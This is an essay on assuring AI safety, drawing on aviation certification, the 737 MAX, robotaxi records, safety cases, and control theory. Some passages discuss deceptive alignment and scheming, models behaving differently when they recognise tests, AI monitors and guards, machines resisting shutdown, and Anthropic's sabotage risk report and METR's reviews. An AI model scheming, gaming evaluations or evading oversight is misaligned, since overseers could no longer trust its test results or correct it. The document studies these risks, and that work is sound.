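The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* states that conventional methods assume that "a designer can explain every aspect of the system design". The FAA published it in the summer of 2024, four years after its European counterpart's first roadmap (AIN, *FAA Publishes First Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, 2024). The FAA plans to begin with uses in which a failure would do little harm. It also separates learned AI, which the manufacturer freezes before delivery, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service and needs its own methods.

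Another of the FAA's principles is to avoid personifying AI. It wants people to treat AI as a computer, partly so that nobody can shift responsibility onto the software. A pilot who thinks of the system as a colleague may also expect it to fail the way a colleague would. Premise 3 does not depend on personification, even though some people discuss what an AI system "wants". It also applies to a heater that warms its own thermometer.

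The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA 2026) set out its approach to AI for Asian and Pacific regulators in September. It sorts AI systems into levels by how much they leave to people. Level 0 systems only gather and analyse information, while level 3 systems may operate with little or no human involvement. EASA's 2024 guidance covered levels 1 and 2, and it published a draft of the next edition in June 2026. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that AI cannot be a reason to lower safety expectations.

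Binding European rules for AI in aviation are not yet in place. EASA proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was still working towards those requirements in September.

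A draft standard from the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE sets the clearest limits. Their joint committee began work in 2019. Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* reports that the committee concluded in 2021 that existing standards were inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe a first edition for models that learn from labelled examples and then stop learning, and only up to level C. Engineers cannot use the standard for systems whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

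The document's first edition leaves reinforcement learning to a second edition, and that exclusion alone would rule out today's frontier models. The committee had about 1,800 comments to work through and was aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE now lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December.

After seven years, manufacturers and regulators have a draft that excludes learned software from any job in which its failure could kill someone. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year US research project, also concludes that safety-critical uses still require significant advances in assurance and certification. But some of the excluded systems might prevent accidents, and EASA itself says that certain AI applications have a demonstrable safety benefit.

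### What testing cannot show

If nobody can trace a neural network's behaviour to its requirements, testing it for a very long time does not solve the problem for failures in the top row of the severity table. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, explain why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

Suppose a system fails at random, at an average rate of *λ* per hour. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is

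e^(−*λT*)

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less often than *λ* times per hour, testers need it to run without failure for about 3/*λ* hours. A system failing at that rate would have only about a 5% chance of lasting that long, since *e*⁻³ is about 0.05. For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the test would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years on one unit. A thousand units running day and night would need more than three centuries, and a change to the software would mean starting the test again.

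Butler and Finelli used a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a whole ten-hour flight. They calculated that, at that failure rate, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure if they tested a single unit, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 at once.

They also looked for shortcuts. Programmers could fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. One program in an earlier experiment failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug fix and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but by then bugs would appear so rarely that finding the 23rd would take another 340,000 years. (The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence.)

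Separate teams could also write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million inputs and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such failures are independent by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent failures would, presumably because different programmers find the same things difficult. Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept lower reliability or give up on demonstrating high reliability by experiment.

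The argument has exceptions. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli's own arithmetic also shows that testing can be practical for slow systems. If a program makes one decision a day and testers can run ten of its decisions a second, the test takes about 16 months.

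AI developers can use a version of that exception, since they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Three million test prompts without a dangerous answer would support a claim that fewer than one answer in a million is dangerous. A test of 10,000 prompts with the same result supports only a claim of fewer than 3 in 10,000. If the model then answers 100 million prompts a day, it could still give almost 30,000 dangerous answers daily after passing the smaller test perfectly.

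Even those claims require that someone judge every answer correctly and that the test prompts resemble what users will send. The model also has to behave the same way in tests as in use, which not all models do. When an AI agent spends days on a single task, testers have very few results to count.

No feasible amount of testing would be enough to rule out a failure that must never happen. Aviation engineers get around this by examining the design, but AI developers cannot do the same until they can explain how a model produces its behaviour. The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence of safety. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 5% a year, there would be about a 60% chance of going ten years without one.

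### How unlikely is unlikely enough

The severity table follows a rule that the philosopher Huw Price wants people to apply to AI. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) says that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

Commercial airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. Price suggests this rate as a very crude upper bound on the risk that people should accept from a technology that threatens the whole species.

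Even if each of the five steps in Winfield's takeover scenario had only a 10% chance, the total risk would be 100 times Price's limit. A sceptic would therefore have to show that the average step has a probability below about 4%, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that. Price also points out that confident estimates can differ widely. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded, NASA's managers put the risk of a catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at around 1 in 100.

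His benchmark is incomplete because he does not say what counts as a flight for AI. A limit of one in 10 million per AI model would allow far more total risk than one in 10 million per century.

A more serious worry is that anyone can imagine a catastrophe and demand that others disprove it, which is what bothered Winfield about faster-than-light travel. Price partly answers this by saying we should listen to experts where they can be identified, and many leading AI researchers have given warnings. The median answer in the survey by Grace and colleagues was 5%. On that evidence the risk is well worth taking seriously, but Price's rule does not settle how much to spend on it or whether to halt development. Aviation puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, who must show that an aircraft is safe before it carries passengers.

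### When certification fails

The system depends on rating the severity of each failure correctly, and Boeing got one rating wrong on the 737 MAX. The aircraft's large engines tended to lift its nose in certain manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing's analysts rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" because they assumed pilots would recognise the problem and react within seconds. Partly because of that rating, Boeing could let MCAS rely on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two.

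In October 2018 a faulty reading on a Lion Air flight activated MCAS repeatedly until the aircraft dived into the sea off Indonesia. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way the following March. The two accidents killed 346 people.

MCAS did what its requirements specified. Each time the pilots corrected it, the software paused for five seconds and pushed the nose down again, because the sensor still showed the nose too high. The Ethiopian crew cut the power to the motor that moves the tail, as Boeing had advised, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel, and they appear to have switched the power back on. To the pilots, the machine must have seemed to be resisting correction. One bad input caused this without any planning by the software, so an engineer who rejects premise 3 still has a reason to worry about whether people can overrule a machine.

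Other checks failed as well. During development, Boeing increased the tail movement that MCAS could command from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees without updating the safety analysis it had given the FAA. The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, then kept it grounded for 20 months.

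The aviation industry recovered from this mistake because it could repair the aircraft afterwards. Under premise 4, people may not have that option with AI. An AI developer that rates the dangers of its own model is in much the same position as Boeing's analysts, but its method is less settled and it has far less experience of past accidents.

### Five lessons from self-driving cars

Cummings worked as senior safety adviser at the US highway safety agency from late 2021. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023) she draws five lessons from that time:

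- Automation moves human error to a different place. The mistake shifts from the driver, at the end of a chain of events, to the programmer at the beginning, where it is harder to catch.
- Nobody can foresee all the ways in which AI will fail. Cars from several makers brake hard for no obvious reason. By May 2022 the agency had 758 complaints about this from owners of two Tesla models.
- Estimating probabilities is no substitute for judgement. In June 2022 a robotaxi from the company Cruise was turning left when its software predicted that an oncoming car would turn too, although that car was going too fast to do so. The robotaxi stopped in the middle of the junction and the other car hit it.
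- AI needs constant maintenance. In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. The software had placed the rear of the bus where an ordinary bus would end, and had rejected laser readings that located it correctly.
- A failure can spread well beyond the machine. Twenty Cruise cars lost their connection to the company's remote staff at the same time, causing a huge traffic jam.

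Cummings argues that language models share these weaknesses because their outputs are also guesses based on statistical patterns. In 2023 she distinguished the two by the harm they can do, since a car can kill while a language model may produce nonsense. That difference shrinks once a company lets a language model operate other systems.

She dismisses talk of superior machines. She complains that the debate is in the hands of an industry with a conflict of interest and "Chicken Littles who claim machines have achieved the ability to outsmart humans". A few months after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, she said that demanding a ban on AI, or even a pause, was irresponsible. But she wants regulators to set operating limits, issue permits and stop deferring to companies.

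The insult applies only to people who thought machines had already outsmarted humans. Russell and most others who warn about AI were talking about future systems, and crashes in 2022 are weak evidence about those. Cummings's opposition to a pause is also less absolute than it sounds, because a regulator that issues permits can refuse them, and a developer without a permit has to stop. She would make that decision case by case, on evidence about a particular system, whereas the letter's signatories wanted to stop a whole class of training at once.

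Her interview in September 2026 has much the same emphasis. When she put people in a driving simulator for four hours, their brain activity dropped after about 20 minutes, even though they were driving. Supervising a self-driving car is presumably even duller. Her team also drove cars in automatic mode towards an inflatable dummy a couple of hundred times at 40 miles an hour, and found that one system now on the market could not reliably detect a pedestrian.

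Cummings says of giving language models control of weapons, "There has never been a worse idea." She responds to the idea of putting them in nuclear reactors by saying "no" five times. People who fear loss of control would also want both uses prohibited, though she does not mention that risk.

Her reason is that neural networks are "nondeterministic by design", so the same question gets different answers. This variation is mostly a choice about how to run them, since chatbots pick their words partly at random and developers can largely turn this off. Slides from the FAA (2024) describe learned AI as deterministic. Her 2023 article makes a better argument, that merely reordering the words of a prompt can change the answer. A system that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can still have that fault, and testing a few thousand prompts would not find every case.

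### Koopman's missing nines

Philip Koopman has worked on the safety of self-driving cars since the mid-1990s and recently retired from Carnegie Mellon University. His 2025 book, *Embodied AI Safety*, uses robotaxis to draw lessons for any AI that acts in the physical world. In *Just Turn Off All the Computers*, an episode of the Embedded podcast, a host asked him whether the singularity would happen in his lifetime. "I have no opinion on that," he said, then joked that time was running out because he had just retired, and guessed that it would not. He did not say there whether he thought superintelligence would be dangerous.

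He worries that machine learning can perform well and still be too unreliable for life-critical systems. An accuracy of 99% is excellent for machine learning, he says, but a life-critical system has "six more nines to go", which would reduce failures from one in 100 to one in 100 million.

Companies often try to close this gap with a human supervisor, but Koopman thinks this sets people up to fail. After a car has stopped at a thousand red lights, its driver will not be ready when it runs the next one. Someone watching a capable AI system for signs of misbehavior has the same problem. Koopman borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for a supervisor whose real function is to absorb the blame.

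Koopman also did much of the work on UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020. DO-178C relies on traceable code, and learned software is not traceable. UL 4600 instead requires the company to present a safety case and to keep checking its assumptions against what happens on the road. It also gives long lists of hazards to consider, but sets no pass mark for driving skill. The standard is voluntary in the United States, and Koopman says that some robotaxi companies do not follow existing safety standards.

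Koopman once rode in a company's robotaxi, then examined the hardware design and found that the big red emergency button fed into the same computer that drove the car. If that computer had frozen, the button might have done nothing. His reaction was "I am sorry I rode in your vehicle," and he has since heard that the company fixed the problem. He wants an off switch that works whatever the computer does, because computers crash. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead asked when a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. Researchers worried that a machine might resist shutdown would want the same wiring here as engineers worried that it might fail.

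### Waymo's record

Waymo's driverless cars are the best evidence that these specialists are too pessimistic. The company opened fully driverless rides to the general public in 2020, and its own analyses have found that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Cummings wrote in 2023 that people who expected autonomous cars to be safer were ignoring how error-prone software is. Waymo's figures on injuries in ordinary driving are strong evidence against her view, even allowing for the fact that the company did the analysis and chose the comparison. Remote staff help cars that get stuck, so the figures reflect the work of people as well as machines.

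This record is weaker evidence about rarer events. Americans drive about 80 million miles for each road death. By the same 95% rule, a fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show that it has a lower death rate. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that would take about 10 million hours, less than half a percent of the hours an airliner's target would require.

Crash statistics also leave out failures that don't involve a collision. In her IEEE Spectrum article, Cummings describes Cruise cars driving through active firefighting scenes and over downed power lines, and adds that Waymo has had similar problems. She thinks these cars handle common settings well but struggle when the world does not match their training data. Koopman, in a talk listed by the Autonomous Vehicle Technology Expo (2026), argues that safety should mean satisfying many separate constraints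 instead of minimising total risk. By that standard, a car with a low injury rate could still be unsafe if it drove through fire scenes.

A per-mile average is also a poor guide to faults that affect every car at once. Koopman calls these common cause failures. His example is the DC-10 airliner, whose three hydraulic lines ran so close together that if a cargo door burst open and the floor collapsed, all three could be cut. Waymo's cars share software and depend on the same remote staff. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, they stopped and waited to hear from their operators, which according to Cummings left the city in gridlock. The millions of uneventful trips before then were little help in predicting this. Copies of a widely used AI model have the same weakness on a larger scale. California took Cruise's driverless cars off the road in October 2023 by suspending the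 company's permits, but most copies of such a model operate without anything like those permits.

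## Safety cases and the dispute over borrowing them

Safety cases, the structured arguments that UL 4600 asks companies for, are much older than that standard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to British nuclear regulation, which formally introduced it in 1965. Britain extended it to offshore oil and gas in 1992, four years after the Piper Alpha platform exploded, killing 167 people. Engineers now also write safety cases for cars, health care and high-rise buildings.

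The main attraction of safety cases is that the regulator does not have to know the technology better than the operator does. The regulator sets a goal, and the operator chooses how to meet it and has to show that the method works. A detailed rulebook covers only the hazards its writers thought of. This helps explain why safety cases appeal to people who want to regulate frontier AI, since nobody yet knows what the detailed rules should be.

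### Claims, arguments and evidence

The hospital's dosing assistant is a convenient example. Suppose the hospital wants to show that the assistant will not cause an overdose by relying on an out-of-date kidney test. Its safety case might look like this:

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | On this hospital's adult wards, the assistant will not cause an overdose by relying on an out-of-date kidney test |
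| Argument | A test can mislead because it is old or because the patient's kidneys have suddenly got worse, so the case needs a claim about each |
| Claim about old tests | The software refuses to recommend a dose if the latest test is more than a day old |
| Evidence | Engineers gave it 500 records with older tests, and it refused every time |
| Claim about sudden changes | When a new test shows a sharp decline, the laboratory phones the ward and the ward stops the next dose |
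| Evidence | In three months there were 40 sharp declines, and the ward stopped the dose each time |

The main claim is limited to a named place and group of patients because the evidence would not carry over to a children's ward, or to a hospital whose laboratory does not phone. The argument explains why the two smaller claims should be enough to support the main claim. Without it, a reader would have test results but no easy way to notice that a hazard had been left out.

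Both pieces of evidence are weaker than they look. Forty successes out of 40 support only the claim that the laboratory and the ward fail less than about 7% of the time. The 500 refusals show that the software reads the date on the record. If that date is when the laboratory filed the result rather than when the nurse took the blood, a three-day-old sample could pass as fresh.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, describe a method for catching such gaps in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024). They separate what engineers measured from the useful claim drawn from it, and want the case to show how the measurement supports the claim. They call a recorded doubt, such as the one about dates, a defeater. The hospital must either refute it, for instance by checking how the laboratory dates its results, or openly accept it as a remaining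 risk.

### From reactors to AI models

In March 2024 Joshua Clymer and three colleagues proposed safety cases for advanced AI. Marie Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI published a similar proposal that October. Both groups pointed out that safety-critical industries already used safety cases. Feakins and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies frontier AI, made safety cases part of its research agenda the same year. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks.

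McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, summarise the four kinds of argument that Clymer's group thought a developer could make:

- Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- Control: existing safeguards would prevent one.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause a catastrophe, but it reliably behaves as intended.
- Deference: an AI adviser at least as credible as human experts judges the model to be safe.

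Clymer's group expected developers to rely on different arguments as models became more powerful. An argument from inability no longer holds once the model is able to cause a catastrophe. McDermid and colleagues doubt it even before then, because it depends on the red team's skill, and they question how strong it can be when nobody fully understands the model. They are more critical of deference to AI advisers, because an adviser trained on the same data may share the model's faults.

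### Starting before the design is fixed

Clymer's and Buhl's groups justified safety cases partly by citing the record of such cases in other industries. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record is relevant only if developers adopt the methods as well as the name. One published template, for instance, attaches evidence directly to the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. It omits the argument connecting the two, which a reviewer would need to judge whether the tests covered the right attacks.

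Their main objection is that Clymer's group concentrated on the decision to release a model, which is too late to start a safety case. In that approach, a developer trains the model, tests it, finds nothing alarming and then argues that it is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines. Engineers test an engine against bird strikes, but they consider it safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, with testing as only one step in the process. A safety case, they argue, should therefore begin before anyone builds the system and stay in use until the system is retired.

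The difference matters because early decisions can remove a hazard, while later ones can often only contain it. Before training, a developer can filter material about weapons out of the data, or reject a design whose reasoning people could not read. Once the model exists, changing either decision may mean training it again, which costs much more than adding guardrails.

Feakins and colleagues somewhat idealise their own tradition, however. A year earlier, McDermid, Jia and Habli, who also co-wrote the Feakins paper, said that traditional safety engineering had focused on the deployment decision and given later updates less scrutiny. AI developers may therefore have copied safety engineers' common practice instead of following their recommendation. The recommendation is still right, and the evaluation organisation METR has reached a related view through practice. METR's *June 2026 progress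 report* (2026) describes periodic assessments of a whole company as much more promising, for misalignment, than assessing one model at its public release. By then, the company may have been using the model internally for months.

### The case study

To show what they want, Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case whose main claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The case covers two hazardous events. In the first, the system enables people to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only while someone is assessing it. For each event, the developer must argue that it has controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, and support each argument with evidence. The sketch takes its evidence from published research, including work on data filtering and on classifiers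 that block attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

They work through the weapons risk step by step. A model learns about dangerous topics from its training data, which are too extensive for anyone to remove everything relevant. The developer then trains the model on human feedback so that it refuses dangerous requests. This is imperfect, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before answering. A named risk owner has to accept the remaining risk or take further precautions, and also has to answer for side effects, such as a model that flatters users because human graders liked flattery.

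This procedure is valuable even if every measure is familiar, because it requires somebody to write down why filtering was not enough and assigns the remaining risk to a person who can't later say it belonged to another team.

The method is harder to apply to deceptive alignment, which Feakins and colleagues admit is less clearly defined. As an example of risk reduction, they cite an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which deliberative alignment reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. But the rate could also have fallen because the model became better at recognising tests. The experimenters found that models misbehaved less when they were aware of being tested.

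Bloomfield and Rushby judge evidence by how much it adds to prior belief in a claim, and by whether it would also support the opposite claim. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptively aligned, and that a sound model would pass the tests 95% of the time. If a deceptive model would pass only 5% of the time, a pass lowers the probability of deception to about 0.6%. If a deceptive model would recognise most of the tests and pass 90% of the time, the same test report in the safety case lowers the probability only to 9.5%.

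Feakins and colleagues also have to decide how much precaution is enough. British regulators expect operators to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite, and suggest that this principle eases the difficulty. It does so only if someone puts a finite value on the catastrophe, because preventing an infinite loss would justify any finite cost.

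A precaution that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average, counting only the 8 billion people now alive. At £2 million a life, roughly the figure British officials use for road safety, it would be worth £16 billion. Filtering training data presumably costs far less, though a long delay to a profitable model might not. So AI developers would have to do a great deal under the principle, but only if they could show how far a precaution reduces the risk, which they can't do at present.

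### Safe use of AI, or safe AI

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, observe that as AI makes up more of a system, engineers worry less about using AI safely and more about making the AI itself safe. They think engineers should do the opposite. In their view, aligning an opaque model is an intractable problem, while building a safe system around one is merely difficult.

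They treat the model as an untrusted black box and add a guard, a separate component that checks each output before it has any effect. At the hospital, a short conventional program could reject any dose above the maximum for the patient's weight and kidney function. Engineers could verify every line without knowing how the model chose the dose. Guards are most useful when checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

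Dobbe reaches a similar conclusion from Leveson's work, but Bloomfield and Rushby are more explicit about where it becomes hard to apply. They describe a range of systems, from a self-driving car with plenty of conventional engineering around the AI to a general language model that can use a computer and do almost any office job. Correct results are hard to define for the language model, so no short program can check them. The checker will probably need AI as well, and Bloomfield and Rushby want it to be different from the model it monitors and demonstrably more reliable.

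The usual reply to Bloomfield and Rushby is that a general-purpose model has no fixed use or operating domain, so at least part of the argument has to be about the model itself. They had largely conceded this in 2024. They divide the safety process for a system such as an autopilot into eight steps, from a description of its environment to the final safety case. The first five, which include finding the hazards and checking that the safety requirements cover them all, depend on knowing where the system will operate, and the developer of a general model does not know this. Bloomfield and Rushby leave those steps to the companies that build applications, and ask what general claims about the model would help those companies most.

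Their 2025 paper is sceptical about existential risk. They accept that even an unlikely existential threat would call for "massive assurance", and complain that regulators focus on trivial tests instead. Anyone who fears such a threat could agree with that, but they also call the focus on it a distraction, because they think AGI is remote and that humanity owes its power more to cooperation and culture than to intelligence. They made that forecast about AGI in October 2025, and less than a year later Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, described an apparent acceleration in AI progress. The point about cooperation is not very reassuring either, since copies of an AI model can also work together.

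They expect the response to an existential threat to come from outside the system, and give "coordinated destructive resistance" as an example, presumably meaning that people would act together to destroy the machines. This might work, but only if people noticed the threat and agreed about it while they could still act, which premise 4 puts in doubt.

### Upstream and downstream

McDermid and colleagues try to connect the two kinds of work. They call safety engineering for a particular use "downstream". For example, the same humanoid robot needs a limit on its force in a care home, where it may touch frail people, and a dependable way to disable it in a factory, where a maintenance worker may be within its reach. "Upstream" safety concerns the general model and what it could do regardless of who uses it.

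The proposed connection between upstream research and downstream engineering is information about how models fail. Upstream researchers know, for example, that models often do worse when conditions differ from their training data, but this is too general to count as a hazard. A downstream engineer can apply it to a car that learned to drive in France and then crosses into Germany, asking whether there are unfamiliar signs, whether familiar signs have the same meaning, and whether they are large enough for the car to detect at the same distance. The answers may reveal a specific way the car could hit somebody.

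Their safety case has separate modules for the system and for the model inside it. The hospital would make its own claims about its wards, laboratory and staff, and rely on the developer's module for claims about the model. If the developer replaced the model, the hospital would know which parts of its own argument to check again.

Carmakers already do something like this for parts designed before anyone knows which vehicle they will go into. McDermid and colleagues have found it hard even for an electric motor, because a designer might put one on the rear axle, one at each wheel, or use some other arrangement, and each has to be analysed. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses, so its developer could never finish such an analysis. The developer can realistically offer a list of known weaknesses and the conditions in which they appeared, which is less than an application builder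 would like but more informative than a benchmark score.

Some dangers arise outside any approved application. For example, someone who steals a model's weights can use the model without writing a safety case. McDermid and colleagues compare such dangers to an aircraft engine that bursts and throws out fragments, cutting power, fuel and hydraulic lines at once. They suggest that a national AI regulator should handle dangers that cut across industries, while existing regulators deal with uses in their own fields. A maritime agency can judge an AI system that plans a ship's voyage, but it has neither the authority nor the staff to consider what happens if every transport booking system fails on the same day.

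This division of labour is better than choosing between safe AI and safe use. It also shows that the argument about the model can't be only part of the argument about a product, since some of the worst outcomes involve no product.

### When the argument becomes paperwork

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that the people preparing it had already assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the work as a box-ticking exercise, a practice safety specialists call "paper safety".

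Critics in AI safety have the same worry. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in 2025 that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence about risk. Feakins and colleagues answer that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect such evidence throughout development. That describes the ideal fairly, but the Nimrod's safety case fell short of it even though it came from an industry with long experience of writing safety cases.

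People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for reasons to believe it, and a company with a release date has an even stronger motive to do so. Bloomfield and Rushby regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in assurance, and their defeaters are one remedy. Clymer's group suggested another, in which a red team would present regulators with a "risk case" against the developer's safety case.

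Safety specialists disagree about that suggestion. McDermid, Jia and Habli thought it might have considerable merit, given the uncertainty about advanced AI. Feakins, Habli and Morgan object that the UK Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them, and that the people who invented risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. That history is a poor reason to reject the idea for AI. If a developer's staff tend to overlook evidence against their own product, paying other people to look for it seems an obvious precaution.

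### Anthropic's report and METR's review

Anthropic's risk reports can be compared with what the specialists ask for. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions by Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. One commentary, *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, called this the first time a developer had made "something like a safety case for a model". In a much longer report in August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from very low to low.

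The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist without Anthropic knowing. The report supports this second claim with four smaller ones, which draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, how Anthropic trained the current models, and its tests of them.

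In form, this meets several of Feakins and colleagues' objections. It covers about half a year instead of a single release, includes use inside the company, and makes claims about training as well as the finished models. It also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), found the substance much weaker. Their best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* was that the risk was indeed low as of July. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. In Clymer's terms, they mostly accepted the argument from inability, which weakens as models become more capable.

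They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The second criticism is the most damaging by Bloomfield and Rushby's standard, because if the methods would give much the same result whether the risk was low or high, the result is poor evidence that it is low.

The review was also far less independent than certification. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

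METR had better access for a companion review in November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Even with more access, reviewers would still have to decide what to check. Cotra points out that AI companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Without anything like the agreed objectives of DO-178C, METR's reviewers had to judge for themselves what would have been adequate.

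## What control theory can and cannot guarantee

Control theorists are used to proving that a system will stay within stated limits, which is a stronger assurance than the best guess METR's reviewers could offer about Anthropic's models. Some control theorists think their mathematics could help provide such proofs for AI. In April 2017 Edwin Chong, then president of the IEEE Control Systems Society, wrote to members about the risk that people might lose control of intelligent machines. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes Chong's view that "the control problem is one of controlling controllers" and is not all that different, in principle, from textbook control problems.

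Textbook problems come with equations for the system, however, and nobody has such equations for a language model.

### State, stability and the safe set

Control engineers describe a system by its state, the list of numbers they need to predict what it will do next. They write the state as *x*, the controller's action as *u*, and the dynamics, the rule for how the state changes over time, as

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *u*)

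A state is stable if the system tends to return to it after a disturbance, as a heated room does after somebody opens the door. A system is controllable if the right actions can move it from any state to any other. Two identical rooms that share one boiler and always receive equal heat are not controllable, because any difference between their temperatures fades at the same rate whatever the boiler does. If the only thermometer shows their average temperature, the difference is also unobservable, meaning that no series of readings would reveal it.

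Safety is a weaker requirement than controllability. The engineer chooses a function *h*(*x*) that measures the margin of safety, and the controller only has to keep the system in the safe set, which is every state where *h*(*x*) ≥ 0. The two rooms are uncontrollable in the technical sense, but if their owner only wants both below 30°C, switching off the boiler in time is enough to keep them safe on any day cooler than that.

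### Reachability analysis

A system can reach a state where nothing has gone wrong yet but no control action can prevent failure. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) gives the example of a car approaching stationary traffic on a fast road. If the car is travelling at 30 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop. It can stop with 25 metres to spare if the traffic is 100 metres ahead, but if the traffic is only 60 metres ahead, braking can no longer prevent a crash, even though the car has not hit anything yet.

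Reachability analysis finds these doomed states in advance. The engineer marks the failure set, here the states in which the car has hit the traffic, and works out from which other states a controller could avoid it forever. The usual tool is a safety value function *V*, which gives the smallest margin the system will ever have if the controller does its best and every disturbance does its worst. For a car at distance *d* and speed *v* with braking power *a*,

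*V* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*)

*V* is 25 in the first case and −15 in the second. The largest possible safe set is every state where *V* is zero or more. If ice might reduce the braking power to 4, the worst-case stopping distance grows to 112.5 metres, and even the car with 100 metres to go is outside the set. The analysis assumes the worst effect the ice could have within stated limits, so the guarantee holds for any effect within those limits.

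Calculating *V* takes far more computation as the number of variables grows. A traditional method divides each variable's range into a grid and calculates *V* at every point. With 100 values per variable, the car's two variables require 10,000 points, but a system with six variables requires a trillion. Bajcsy and Fisac describe substantial progress in using neural networks to approximate *V* for larger systems, but engineers then need separate evidence that the approximation is accurate.

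### Barrier functions and a cart in the wind

A control barrier function replaces the search through all possible futures with a rule that the controller can check at each moment. The rule limits how quickly the system may use up its margin. In the version that *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) applies to robots, it caps the fraction of the margin that the system can lose in one step. In continuous time, the simplest form is

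d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

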